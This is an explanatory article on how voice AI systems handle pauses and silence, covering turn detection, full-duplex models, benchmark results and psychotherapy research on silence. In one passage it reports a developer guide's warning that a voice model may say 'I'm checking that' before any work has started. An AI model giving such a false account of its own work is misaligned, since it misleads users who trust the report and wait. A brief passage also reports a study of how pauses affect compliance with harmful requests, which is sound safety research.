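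That fallback exposes a limit of all these detectors, which can't leave a silence after a turn that really has ended, as a friend might after "and then I didn't go". They estimate how likely it is that the user has finished, and the system speaks once that likelihood is high enough or the wait is long enough. When Bastani and Modarressi set OpenAI's semantic detection to low eagerness, it mostly delayed replies and rarely prevented them.

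A developer can keep a voice system from speaking into pauses without changing the model. OpenAI's interface lets an application switch off automatic replies and still receive a signal when the user stops speaking. The application can then use its own rule to decide whether to request a reply, but the developer has to write that rule and make it better than a timer.

The user can also decide when a turn is over. With push-to-talk, the system listens while the user holds a button and responds after they release it, however long they pause. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all let developers turn off automatic detection for this purpose, and Lea and colleagues mention a similar feature on the iPhone. Push-to-talk gives the speaker the same control that the "send" button gives someone typing, and it works as well for a person with a severe stutter as for anyone else. But a man with his head in his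 hands may not want to hold down a button, or may forget to.

### Models that can produce silence

A full-duplex model never has to answer at any particular point. It runs in short frames, and in each one it takes in a little of the user's audio and produces a little of its own, which can be silence. A three-second pause spans many frames, and in each of them the model can either stay silent or start talking.

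*FLM-Audio* (2025) describes two ways to build these models. Time-division multiplexing interleaves what the model hears and what it says in a single sequence, while native full-duplex models process the two streams in parallel. *BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) takes the native approach, using a single language model instead of the external detector that turn-based speech models depend on.

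Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, and PersonaPlex, from the chip company NVIDIA, are full-duplex models that developers can run on their own machines. Neither has an endpointer, so no timer triggers a reply during a pause, but the models still have to learn when to wait. In Bastani and Modarressi's test, they were the only systems that regularly stayed silent during a pause, but when they did speak, they cut in sooner than the other systems.

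OpenAI has brought this design to a mass-market product. Uberti and Malkani describe how GPT‑Live removes the turn detector from the audio path. Audio streams continuously into and out of the voice model, and many times a second the model can speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. No timer triggers a reply if the man stops after "And then I...".

Some turn detection remains because ChatGPT still has to show the conversation as separate messages, which some of OpenAI's safety and analytics software also requires. A server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out whose turn it is, and treats the latest message as provisional until one speaker has held the turn for long enough. It is designed to avoid making a separate message out of an "mm hmm" from the assistant. The server can still decide too early or too late, but it can correct a message on a screen a second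 later, whereas the assistant can't take back an interruption.

A model that must deliver every frame on time has little time for reasoning. OpenAI's voice model therefore passes difficult questions, web searches and other tasks to a second model while it keeps the conversation going. In ChatGPT, the second model was GPT‑5.5 at launch, and developers can choose their own, such as GPT‑6 Astra. To save time, the system gives the second model the conversation so far before it is needed. Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model can't hide the delay if an answer is slow enough, so a user who asks a hard question may still hear silence while the system works on the answer.

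The second model does the deeper reasoning, but the voice model controls the conversation, so the voice model normally decides whether to leave a grieving man alone for another few seconds. Its designers chose it for fluency and speed. It may judge such moments well, but having a very capable model in the background is no evidence that it does.

### Asking GPT‑Live to listen quietly

Because the voice model controls when it speaks, instructions can now influence the timing. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for developers, suggests the line "Keep listening while the user pauses to think" for assistants that react to pauses. One of its sample prompts describes a fractions tutor who listens mostly in silence, with an occasional quiet "mm-hm" that doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. Another describes a Hindi tutor who allows long pauses, unfinished sounds and false starts, and waits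 until the learner asks for feedback or says they are ready.

Developers set backchannels separately, and can ask for frequent ones or forbid them. According to the guide, a rule against all overlapping speech can suppress backchannels the developer wanted to keep. A developer can also limit full replies to certain topics, so that the assistant otherwise keeps listening. A prompt for someone in mourning might combine the Hindi tutor's patience with very sparse backchannels and a rule to offer no advice until the person asks.

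The same instructions can also make a model interrupt. The guide includes a debating partner who must object while the user is still making a claim, without waiting for a pause. Whether a full-duplex model waits therefore depends on what the developer wrote, which users can't easily find out.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT will stay quiet and listen if a user asks it to, which is what Toback wanted on his drive. His request had no effect on the timer in the older design, but in GPT‑Live such a request goes to the model that controls when the system waits.

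OpenAI states that instructions can encourage GPT‑Live to yield when the user interrupts but don't precisely control when it stops, and that it may keep talking briefly. Its behaviour can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Stopping the voice doesn't stop the second model, which continues its task until the application cancels it.

Where silence is essential, OpenAI tells developers to have the application control playback, so that it can keep sound from reaching the loudspeaker whatever the model produces. This reliably prevents interruptions, but the application then needs to know when to turn the sound back on. Doing so after a fixed time has the same problem as a silence timer. A button or an agreed phrase would avoid that problem, as long as the user remembers it.

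The model also needs instructions on whether to speak during a background task. The guide shows one coding assistant that says "Okay, looking it up" and then stays quiet until it has the result, and another that chats about its progress. It also cautions that when the model says "I'm checking that", the work may not have started. A user who trusts that statement could sit through a long silence for nothing.

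### Ignoring speech that isn't relevant

Google's proactive audio prevents a different kind of unwanted reply by letting a Gemini model stay silent when speech isn't relevant to it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, a developer tells the model to join in only when the topic is Italian cooking. Gemini stays silent when one person says she loves cooking and another says he prefers French food, but answers when someone asks how to make a pizza.

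This feature would help when the man's sister looks into the kitchen and he tells her he needs two more minutes. It would help less with the pause in his story, because everything he says about his mother is relevant. By default, Google's interface still uses a silence timer to divide speech into turns, so a relevant but unfinished sentence can reach the model as though it were complete. The model might still wait, but Google describes the feature in terms of topics and background chatter, and does not promise that it will wait when a speaker hesitates.

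Google's pricing gives developers a small reason to use it. Google charges for the audio Gemini listens to, but charges for output only when Gemini responds, so silence costs less than a reply. OpenAI charges a flat five cents a minute for GPT‑Live's voice layer, whether or not it speaks.

### Planners that wake up and may say nothing

In text chat, a program can put off a reply for minutes or days. In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) proposes a planner that runs when the user sends a message, at scheduled times, and when a regular "pacemaker" wakes it. Each time, it may send one or more messages, schedule something for later, or stay silent. It can read a message now and decide later whether to answer, which Yang distinguishes from merely replying slowly.

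The planner also has to reconsider every planned message before sending it. Yang's example is a user who says she has a job interview the next day. The system plans to wish her luck in the morning, but she then writes that the interview has been cancelled. A simple scheduler would send the message anyway. Yang's planner would check it against the latest information and withdraw or rewrite it.

If the man had typed "and then I" and put the phone down, this planner could have stayed silent and checked again ten minutes later. But Yang worries that a planner might choose silence every time, and so adds an optional limit on how long it can stay silent. Once the silence reaches that limit, the system must make contact at the next opportunity, unless outside rules such as the user's quiet hours forbid it. That makes sense for a study partner who has promised to follow up, but when a person wants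 to be left alone, the limit still forces the system to speak, only later.

### What current systems offer

These are the options that the developers' documentation and Bastani and Modarressi's test describe for voice systems in use in late 2026.

| System | How it finds the end of a turn | Can the model choose silence? | Other ways to make it wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's turn-based Realtime models | Silence timer by default, semantic detection as an option | No, if automatic replies are on | Longer timer, low eagerness, automatic replies off |
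| GPT‑Live‑1 | No detector in the audio path | Yes, at any moment | Prompts for patience, playback under the application's control |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Silence timer, about 800 ms by default | Yes, for irrelevant speech | Longer timer, manual signals for the start and end of a turn |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0 Realtime | Silence timer or semantic detection | Not listed as an option | Push-to-talk |
| Moshi, PersonaPlex | No detector | Yes, frame by frame | None needed for the timer, since there isn't one |

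Proactive audio is built into Gemini 3.8 Live, but developers have to switch it on in the older Gemini 2.5 Flash model for live audio. Bastani and Modarressi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google now describes as a legacy preview, so their Gemini results provide little evidence about the current default.

The term "full-duplex" in product descriptions can mislead. Alibaba Cloud's guide *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model* advertises a "full-duplex connection", which means that audio can travel in both directions at once between the user's device and the server, not that the model chooses from frame to frame whether to speak. The guide's semantic mode is supposed to stop sounds such as "uh" from disrupting the conversation, and it can lock onto one person's voice to shut out others in the room. The technical report on the newer Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime does treat silence as one of the model's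 options. But a developer who follows the quick-start example for version 3.0 gets a full-duplex connection with an 800-millisecond silence timer, which would have run out long before the man in the kitchen drew breath.

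## How well do current systems hold back?

Current voice systems rarely choose to stay silent when a speaker pauses. Some have low interruption rates because they are slow, and others because they often fail to reply. The evidence is thinnest for GPT‑Live.

### What machines did where a listener stayed quiet

Bastani and Modarressi checked whether systems stay quiet at moments when a human listener did. They began with 1,395 casual conversations from a Meta collection, in which two people received a topic card and talked for at least seven minutes. They kept the 176 liveliest, using measures such as how evenly the two people shared the speaking time and how often their speech overlapped.

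The researchers wanted pauses that a system might mistake for a cue to speak. They dropped any shorter than 600 milliseconds and any in which the listener spoke, and they favoured pauses that didn't follow a word such as "and" or "the", which would have signalled that the speaker hadn't finished. GPT‑4o then used the surrounding transcript to rank the remaining pauses by how tempting it would be to speak. This left 427 pauses, and the main run used a random 300 of them. The researchers also picked 300 finished turns to test how the systems behaved when a reply was due.

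Each system took the listener's place. It received up to 164 seconds of the earlier conversation and a short description of that listener. It then heard the speaker talk, pause and continue, all in real time.

| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the speaker resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT Realtime, 300 ms timer | 1% | 26% | 72% |
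| GPT Realtime, 500 ms timer | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| GPT Realtime, semantic detection | 5% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |

Some rows add up to less than 100 per cent because a system made a sound without words or returned no audio. The semantic row covers only 173 of the pauses.

With a silence timer, the systems that OpenAI, Google and xAI host for developers stayed silent in at most 2 per cent of pauses. That figure reflects the timers and doesn't show what the models would do if they could decline to speak. The tested version of GPT Realtime dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

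Semantic detection, at its most patient setting, reduced takeovers to 6 per cent but hardly increased silence. The system usually spoke after the speaker had resumed, a median of six seconds after the pause ended. Bastani and Modarressi treat these as delayed replies, which may be too harsh. Each recording ended with at least three seconds of added silence, so a system that waited properly and then answered the whole utterance would also count as speaking late. The results don't separate those replies from ones the pause triggered.

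When Moshi and PersonaPlex spoke during a pause, they typically started within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds of its beginning. In a quarter of Moshi's takeovers and three in ten of PersonaPlex's, the model was already talking when the pause began.

When the speaker had finished a turn, GPT Realtime's replies lasted about three and a half times as long as the human listener's, Gemini's more than three times as long and Grok's 1.4 times as long. In a casual chat, a longer reply leaves the other person less room to talk, but it isn't always worse, since an assistant may have information that a friend lacks.

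### When a slow system looks patient

Grok's takeover rate is low because it responds slowly, and response delay affects the other hosted results too. GPT Realtime started speaking about a second into a pause, and the median pause lasted 0.97 seconds, so short pauses often ended before it spoke. It spoke during 5 per cent of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69 per cent of those longer than 2.5 seconds.

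The man in the kitchen paused for three seconds after "And then I...", so the 69 per cent interruption rate is a much better guide for him than the overall rate of 17 or 26 per cent. Because every system interrupted long pauses more often than short ones, an average over mostly short pauses understates how often a system will interrupt someone who needs time.

*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, has a similar problem. It uses 30 hours of recorded conversation between pairs of voice actors, in six styles from storytelling to argument. Three annotators labelled every stretch of speech. A system scores a hit if it responds within three seconds of the real end of a turn, and a false alarm if it responds during a pause before the same speaker goes on. A turn detector responds by signalling that the turn is over, while Gemini and Moshi respond by starting to talk.

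| System | Ends of turns caught | Pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI silence timer | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI semantic detection | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

These are five of the 14 systems. The scoring probably explains much of the gap between Gemini's 2.2 per cent and the 18 per cent that Bastani and Modarressi measured. The median pause in the actors' conversations lasted about half a second, and Gemini typically took more than a second to start speaking, so most pauses would have ended before it replied. A reply that arrives after the speaker has resumed doesn't count as a false alarm. Bastani and Modarressi also left out the shortest pauses.

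Voice activity projection, which predicts who will speak next, did best overall. It quickly detected most ends of turns, with few false alarms. But it only detects turns, so a product that used it would still need time to produce a reply.

### When silence means the system isn't responding

Moshi stayed silent in 39 per cent of pauses, the largest share in Bastani and Modarressi's test, but it also produced no words after 19 per cent of finished turns, where the human listener had replied. PersonaPlex produced none after about 3 per cent. Both models were therefore silent about 20 percentage points more often in pauses than after finished turns. The comparison is rough because the two parts of the test ran differently, but it suggests that Moshi is quieter in general and no better than PersonaPlex at distinguishing pauses from finished turns. In *TurnBench*, Moshi replied to fewer than one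 finished turn in four and gradually fell silent in long sessions.

The same caution applies to Full-Duplex-Bench, a 2025 test that OpenAI uses to promote GPT‑Live. Lu and colleagues warn that it is not the same as FD-Bench. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), it contains 353 pauses, 216 from recordings and 137 synthetic, and measures how often a model takes the turn during them. A model that never spoke would get a perfect score on that part, so the test also includes 119 finished turns, where the model should speak, and cases for interruptions and backchannels. Version 1.5 adds people talking over the model, including a third person who addresses the user.

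*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses real recordings of hesitant speech and gives each system a task to complete with software tools. GPT‑Realtime interrupted least, at 13.5 per cent. Gemini Live 3.1 replied fastest, after about four seconds, but took only 78 per cent of the turns it should have taken. A cascaded system that used OpenAI's GPT‑4o took every turn but needed ten seconds to reply. A developer who wanted a patient assistant could reasonably choose any of the three, depending on whether interruptions, missed turns or long waits would bother users most.

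### What is known about GPT‑Live

OpenAI reports that GPT‑Live‑1 scores 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than the company's turn-based model, GPT‑Realtime‑2.1. The score combines pause handling with turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, so it doesn't show how much better the model is at waiting.

Bastani and Modarressi did not test GPT‑Live. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *InteractionBench* and found no earlier published benchmark results for it. They split 30 spoken sentences in two and put 1.5 seconds of silence between the halves. To pass, a system had to stay silent during the gap, without even a backchannel, and then speak afterwards. GPT‑Live passed between 21 and 23 of the 30. The exact number is uncertain because OpenAI's interface leaves out silent stretches of audio, so the researchers had to reconstruct when each word arrived.

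Across all the timing tests, which also cover backchannels, interruptions and prompt replies, GPT‑Live scored 86 per cent. When He and colleagues used the server's own clock to remove a delay of about 1.5 seconds, the score fell to 56 per cent. Users hear the speech with its delay, so 86 per cent fairly describes what they would have experienced in that set-up. But the inserted pauses were also 1.5 seconds long, so a reply the model started early in a pause could have reached the user just after the pause ended. Over a faster connection, the same behaviour might interrupt people.

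The pause items were also fairly easy. A computer-generated voice stopped in the middle of a scripted sentence, so the grammar usually showed that more was coming, and the silence was half as long as the man's. GPT‑Live still failed at least seven of the 30. These items don't test what it would do after a sentence that sounds complete, such as "My mother died on Sunday".

He and colleagues also tested a cascaded system with a small OpenAI language model. It did best of the seven systems on spoken tasks, with 38 out of 50, but second worst on timing. Among the other six, systems with better timing also tended to do better on the tasks.

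The Gemini results so far come from version 3.1. Google's current 3.8 Live model may behave differently.

### Telling a system to just listen

In *Instruct-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can get a model to listen without interrupting by asking it to. They ran the same synthetic-speech conversations with different instructions and with none. One instruction told the model to listen silently, without interrupting or backchannelling, until the user had clearly finished. A language model judged the results and agreed with human annotators on 89 per cent of 180 sampled judgments.

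| System | Listened silently when told to | Change compared with no instruction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 90.7% | −2.2 |
| Gemini Live | 72.4% | +3.5 |
| PersonaPlex | 66.7% | +5.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | 59.6% | +10.6 |
| Moshi | 12.8% | +1.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 7.1% | −1.0 |

Telling the systems to listen silently made little difference. Only MiniCPM-o's improvement was statistically reliable, so the scores mostly show how each system behaves without the instruction. Fun-Audio-Chat listened silently nine times in ten, but it did so without being told. It also ignored almost every attempt to interrupt or correct it while it was talking, so it is probably not a good example of how to listen.

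Tang and colleagues gave the same conversations to 11 people, who decided about every two seconds what the assistant should do. The instruction to listen raised their accuracy by almost 39 points. Since people could follow the request, vague wording can't explain the models' failure to change. GPT‑Live was not among the six systems tested, so the results can't confirm or refute OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT will stay quiet when a user asks it to.

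In 24 conversations that closely resemble the scene in the kitchen, the user tells a personal, emotional story and stops partway through. Gemini did fairly well when told to listen silently at these moments, doing so in 19 of the 24. When Tang and colleagues told it to give brief acknowledgements instead, such as a quiet "mm", it did so in only 4.

Gemini did far worse when the user said something like "hold on" to keep their turn and then paused. It stayed silent in 2 of 24 conversations when told to do so, but succeeded in 22 when told to give brief acknowledgements. It apparently answered "hold on" with a short phrase regardless of the instruction.

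The same habit shows up in *τ-Voice*, the test built on simulated customer-service calls. A caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and Gemini Live responds, "Sure, take your time." The test counts this as an error because the caller wasn't speaking to the agent, though the same reply would have been kind if a bereaved user had said it to the assistant.

### Speech meant for somebody else

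Customer-service agents often fail to ignore such remarks. In *τ-Voice*, an OpenAI model from February 2026 responded whenever a response was due, but scored only 6 per cent for selectivity, a measure of how well an agent ignores sounds and remarks that need no answer. xAI's agent had an interruption rate of 84 per cent.

In a group conversation, most remarks don't need an answer from any one participant. Bhagtani and colleagues collected more than 120,000 decisions from design meetings, the series *Friends* and earnings calls. At each point, a model read the transcript and decided whether a particular participant should speak next. Its decision counted as correct if it matched what happened in the transcript. The researchers averaged accuracy on the "speak" and "stay silent" cases, so a model that always spoke would score 50 per cent. The best of the eight language models they tested, Gemini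 3.1 Pro, scored 64 per cent on the earnings calls.

Most of the models leaned towards speaking. In *Friends*, GPT‑5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time when others had addressed the character directly, but only 19 per cent when they had mentioned the character without addressing them. An assistant with that bias would often join in when people were talking about it.

People showed the same bias on *Friends*, however. The human judges were right 83 per cent of the time when others addressed the character, but only 28 per cent of the time when others merely mentioned the character. Gemini was right on 34 per cent of those mentions. The researchers didn't test human judges on the meetings or earnings calls, so nobody knows how well people would do on those.

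After fine-tuning, the models scored up to 23 points higher, mainly because they stayed silent more often when silence was right. Some also became worse at joining in when they should have spoken without being addressed. *When2Speak* (2026) generates group conversations that include an AI agent, with a decision to speak or stay silent at each point, so it doesn't rely on what a person happened to do.

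### Knowing why to stay silent

A model can be silent at the right moment for the wrong reason. *CoDeTT* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 18,000 English and Chinese examples, about 300 hours of dialogue. When the system isn't speaking, it should stay silent in five situations: the user is hesitating, there is a noise, the user has asked it to be quiet, someone else is talking, or the user is talking to someone else. Specialised turn detectors did well at recognising finished turns and badly at the rest. FireRedChat, for example, was right in 88 per cent of the English cases where it should speak and 43 per cent of those where it should stay silent.

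Larger models that take in audio directly were more balanced. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right action in about 81 per cent of English cases. Shen and colleagues also had these models name the situation. Gemini recognised a request to be quiet about nine times in ten, but an unfinished sentence only about half the time. When it correctly stayed silent, it gave the wrong reason in just under a fifth of cases. MiniCPM-o did so in 35 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on how much of the earlier conversation it received.

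The reason for staying silent determines what the assistant should do next. If the man is searching for words, the assistant should answer once he has finished, but if he has asked it to be quiet, it should stay silent even then. A model that confuses the two may stay silent during the pause and still speak at the wrong time a few seconds later. Shen and colleagues had the models choose from a list, though, so their results don't show how quickly a model could make the same decision in a live conversation.

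### Longer silences

Nearly all these tests use pauses of a few seconds at most, but *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) includes one in which the user says nothing for 100 seconds after the model's first answer. In one example, the original full-duplex model, Lychee-FD, stayed quiet, while a version with extra reinforcement learning began speaking again nine times. A single "are you still there?" could be reasonable, but 42 per cent of that version's turns answered something the user had never said, with remarks such as "That's wonderful to hear!"

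Assistants that watch video often have to stay silent for long periods. If someone says "tell me when the water boils", the assistant has to say nothing while it simmers, speak once when it boils and then stop. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a separate test from the voice benchmark of the same name, has 1,060 such tasks built from 812 videos. It gives one score for speaking on time and another for staying silent. The silence score falls each time the assistant speaks too early or repeats itself. In 69 of the tasks the event never happens, so the assistant should say nothing.

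Many models can't watch continuously, so the researchers asked them once a second whether to speak. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing but 10.9 for silence. JoyAI-VL, which decides for itself when to speak, scored 66.8 for timing and 29.2 for silence, and it still spoke in nine out of ten videos where nothing called for a response. Volunteers who watched the same kind of video were often slower, scoring 51 to 74 for timing depending on the task, but they scored 61 to 80 for silence.

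To hold back well, a system has to drop only the replies that nobody needs, and most of the systems that Song and colleagues tested couldn't tell which those were. When the researchers deleted replies at random, the systems got better at staying silent but worse at timing their replies. The researchers also paired real events with near misses, such as an action that someone starts but doesn't complete. No openly available model handled even a third of these pairs correctly. Agents that used tools to examine the video were more restrained, but they took about 30 seconds for each decision, which could be too late to warn someone that a pot is about to boil over.

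### What counts as the right choice

Most of these scores compare a system with a person's choice or a rule that researchers wrote, and either can mark a reasonable response as wrong. He and colleagues fail a system that says "mm-hm" during a pause, but in another part of their test they require at least one such acknowledgement during a long turn. Bastani and Modarressi treat the human listener as silent at every pause. When annotators listened again to 20 of those pauses, they heard a backchannel from the listener in seven.

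A few researchers also test what a model does after staying silent. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models on 4,691 moments, more than half of them from real conversations. A model has to stay silent while the user still has the floor, and its later reply has to fit what the user went on to say. An assistant that waited for the man to finish and then read him its original list would pass the first check and fail the second. Across the eight actions tested, which include waiting, ignoring speech and backchannelling, the models were weaker at following through than at acting correctly in the moment.

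Waiting can also prevent a reply to the wrong request. *When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of requests that begin the same way but turn out to be harmless or harmful. A model may answer too soon if a pause comes before the words that reveal which. When the pause came after those words, premature replies stayed close to the rate without any pause, and compliance with harmful requests changed much less than with the earlier pause.

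These checks still assess the system's reply, and none of the main scores measures whether the speaker felt heard, remembered something or said more than they otherwise would have. In all of these tests the user is a synthetic voice, a simulated caller, a written instruction or somebody in an old recording or script, so nobody can ask the user whether the silence helped.

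## What does clinical research show about silence?

Some psychotherapy researchers have asked people what a silence was like for them. Silence turns out to occur in both good and bad therapy. A client who stops talking may be getting close to a painful feeling or may have given up on the conversation, and the therapist has to work out which.

### What clients are doing when they fall silent

The psychologist Levitt classified silences in therapy using clients' own accounts of them. *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk* (Knol, Koole and colleagues, 2020) describes her method. An interviewer played clients the parts of their latest session that contained a pause of at least three seconds and asked what they had been experiencing. Levitt sorted the answers into types and wrote a manual, the Pausing Inventory Categorization System, for recognising these types in transcripts. She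 later grouped them by whether they helped therapy, hindered it or did neither.

| Group | Kind of pause | What the client is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Emotional | Feeling something strongly |
| Productive | Expressive | Looking for the right words |
| Productive | Reflective | Thinking something through |
| Neutral | Mnemonic | Trying to remember |
| Neutral | Associational | Moving from one subject to another |
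| Obstructive | Disengaged | Withdrawing from the subject |
| Obstructive | Interactional | Attending to the therapist instead of the problem |

The man in the kitchen paused for three seconds after "And then I...", which is just long enough to count. He might have been close to tears or trying to remember what he did on Sunday morning, or he might have decided not to tell this story after all. The recording would sound much the same in each case.

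Interviews can reveal differences that a recording doesn't, though clients may remember a moment differently once they hear it again. Researchers who later apply the manual to a transcript have a harder task because they have to infer what the client was doing from the words before and after the pause.

The concept of interactional pauses comes from *Clients' experiences of obstructive silence* (2001), which deals with moments when clients detached themselves from the work of therapy. Psychoanalysts had long read such silences as resistance, an often unconscious unwillingness to go further. They had also read them as attempts to gain control, express helplessness or communicate something unsayable. The 2001 study examined what clients were aware of during these silences, and it recommends ways for therapists to step in when a client feels threatened.

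Much of the silence in successful therapy may be the client thinking. *Silence Is Golden* (Hill, Kline and colleagues, 2019) examined 183 silences in the first five and last five sessions of a successful 73-session treatment. Most fell within the client's turn, often because the client had paused to reflect before continuing, so a therapist who spoke then would have been interrupting. A single successful case can't show that the silences contributed to the success.

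### Do silences go with better outcomes?

*Silences in Psychotherapy* (Levitt and Morrill, 2023) reviewed 33 studies of individual therapy, with a total of 309 clients and 209 therapists, or fewer than ten clients per study on average. The outcomes included symptoms and events within the session, such as clients gaining an insight, putting an experience into words or withdrawing. Silences were associated with both good and poor outcomes.

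The studies varied too much for an ordinary statistical summary, so Levitt and Morrill combined them largely by qualitative methods. They therefore give no single figure for how much silence helps. Such a figure could easily mislead, because the average might be close to zero if productive silences helped and obstructive ones did harm.

Their main conclusion is that therapists were better able to help when they responded to the function of a particular silence, drawing a withdrawn client back into conversation but leaving a reflective one alone. This is different from advising therapists to talk less.

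The task force that commissioned the review rated silences "probably effective" for immediate effects within a session. No technique got a higher rating for these effects, which researchers seldom measure because someone has to code each session moment by moment. The task force did not rate the effect of silence on clients' condition at the end of treatment.

Few studies have directly compared silence with the outcome of therapy. Knol and colleagues describe one on client-centred therapy, in which the therapist mostly follows the client's lead. Researchers used Levitt's manual to compare silences in treatments that had ended well with those in treatments that had ended badly. Emotional, reflective and expressive silences were associated with good outcomes, and the researchers advised therapists to encourage them.

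That advice goes beyond the finding. Clients who can already reflect on their troubles may pause more productively and recover more often, whatever the therapist does. A therapist's silence can give clients room to reflect, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

### What therapists intend and how clients respond

*Therapist use of silence in therapy* (Hill, Thompson and Ladany, 2003) reports a postal survey in which 81 therapists answered questions about a specific occasion when they had used silence. The therapists said they had mainly wanted to help the client reflect or express feelings, encourage responsibility, convey empathy and avoid interrupting the flow of the session. During the silence, they watched the client, thought about the therapy and tried to show interest.

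The surveyed therapists said they would use silence with clients who were actively working on a problem, but not with very disturbed clients. They had learned to use it mostly through clinical experience. The survey is good evidence of what therapists think they are doing, but it can't show whether the client felt the empathy the therapist meant to convey, because only therapists answered.

In *The Shifting Sound of Silence*, Montgomery (2021) interviewed 20 American psychotherapists and came to a similar view of when silence is appropriate. The client's comfort and needs mattered more than the therapist's school of thought, and deliberate silence worked best later in treatment, once a strong relationship existed. Montgomery's categories include both "productive comforting" and "productive discomforting". Therapists therefore don't necessarily take a client's discomfort as a sign that they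 should have spoken, which makes discomfort a less reliable way to tell a harmful silence from a useful one.

The clearest warning about silence comes from *A study of silent disengagement and distressing emotion in psychotherapy* (Stringer, Levitt, and colleagues, 2010), which coded 52 sessions for silences in which clients withdrew or resisted, and compared these with the clients' reports of their symptoms. More disengagement predicted worse scores on a depression questionnaire, both soon after the session and later. It predicted worse scores on a short general symptom checklist only in the near term, and did not reliably predict scores on a third, broader questionnaire.

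The researchers then looked at answers to individual questions about depression. Disengaged silence was associated with lower mood and harsher self-judgment soon after a session, but only the link with self-judgment lasted.

Disengaged silence may not have caused any of this. People who already think badly of themselves may find it harder to stay with a painful subject, so their withdrawal could be a symptom. Either way, a therapist has reason to notice it. If a client has gone quiet because she is ashamed, a therapist who also stays quiet may prolong her shame.

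Some people feel abandoned or judged when a therapist says nothing. *Silence in Practice*, an article for clinicians, quotes the psychoanalyst Michael Balint, who in 1955 described one kind of silence as "a horrible emptiness full of suspicion, hostility, rejection and aggressiveness". This is a clinician's description, so it is weak evidence of how often clients feel that way. Clients' own descriptions of pauses in which they turned their attention to the therapist are closer to direct evidence.

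The professional literature may well underestimate such experiences. *How silence contributes to the performance of sincerity in psychotherapy* points out that most publications on the subject are by practitioners interpreting their own practice, some of whom advise colleagues to be especially tolerant of silence and avoid filling it. A client who felt abandoned might never tell the therapist, and one who quit for that reason would be missing from any study that interviewed clients about their latest session.

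### How a silence gets its meaning

Conversation analysts study a silence by looking at what each speaker does before and after it, rather than asking people what they felt. They work on the principle that the other person in the room also had only that behavior to go on.

Knol and colleagues studied recordings of a woman in her late fifties from Flanders who was in psychodynamic therapy for depression. This kind of therapy explores how a person's past, including feelings outside awareness, affects the present. They chose three of her 20 sessions and looked for moments when the patient reached a point where she could have finished, the therapist said "mh mh" to invite her to continue, and then neither spoke for at least three seconds.

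They found 74 such silences. The patient broke 45 of them, always by saying more about the same subject. The therapist broke the other 29. In 27 of those he moved to a different subject or back to an earlier one, and in two he commented on the silence itself.

Two of the examples show how little one can tell from the length of a silence. In the first session, the woman said she had given up sport and even started taking the lift at work instead of the stairs. She agreed with the therapist that this meant she wasn't doing well. After 9.6 seconds of silence, he asked whether her depression had begun before or after her divorce. In session 18, she said she was looking for a way to say no to her ex-husband. After 8.7 seconds of silence, she wondered whether she would have the strength to tell him how she felt.

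The two silences occurred between the same two people and differed in length by less than a second, and the therapist made the same sound both times. Yet the first closed a subject, while the second took the client further into it. If the therapist had asked about the divorce after eight seconds in session 18, the second silence would have looked just like the first, and nobody would have known what the client was about to say.

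Longer silences could also be productive. While talking about her mother, the woman fell silent for 12 seconds, then 22, then almost 26. The therapist said only "mh mh" and occasionally repeated a few of her words. After the longest silence, she said in an unsteady voice that this was painful.

Knol and colleagues suggest that silence helped the client reach deeper feelings, but her distress could also have caused both the silences and the emotional words that followed. She was most distressed in the session with the most silences (34 of the 74).

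The longest silence they describe lasted almost 72 seconds. The therapist guessed that his client had been lost in thought, and she said she had a peaceful feeling. A little later he asked whether she was sleepy, and she said she felt energetic. Although he had 11 years of clinical experience and had been working with her for months, he still had to ask her how she felt.

Fenner studied the same kind of moment in video recordings of German-language psychodynamic therapy. In 32 sessions, she found 21 silences that met her criteria. They lasted between 3.0 and 13.7 seconds, with an average of 5.5. In one example, a woman who spends all day with her husband describes a flower shop where she always stops at the window. The display calms her and puts her in a different state of mind, which she finds hard to describe. She finishes, lowers her voice and looks at the therapist.

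The therapist says "hm_hm" and carries on writing. The woman looks straight at her for about eight seconds, twiddling her thumbs. Then the therapist asks, "where are you then?", and the woman tries to explain.

The therapist and the woman had each offered the other the next turn, and each had declined it. Fenner thinks the woman may have had nothing more to say, or may have needed help to say more. By staying silent, the therapist implied that she could continue unaided, and when she didn't, the therapist's question made it easier for her to continue. Therapists ended 11 of these 21 silences with a question, six with an interpretation (their own view of what lay behind the patient's words), and four by challenging the patient or restating part of what the patient had said.

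These figures don't show how often therapists end silences, because Fenner included only silences that a therapist ended. She also left out four silences after which the therapist changed the subject. Long mutual silences were unusual at this point in a session. More often, the patient went on talking after the therapist's "hm_hm", or the therapist soon stepped in.

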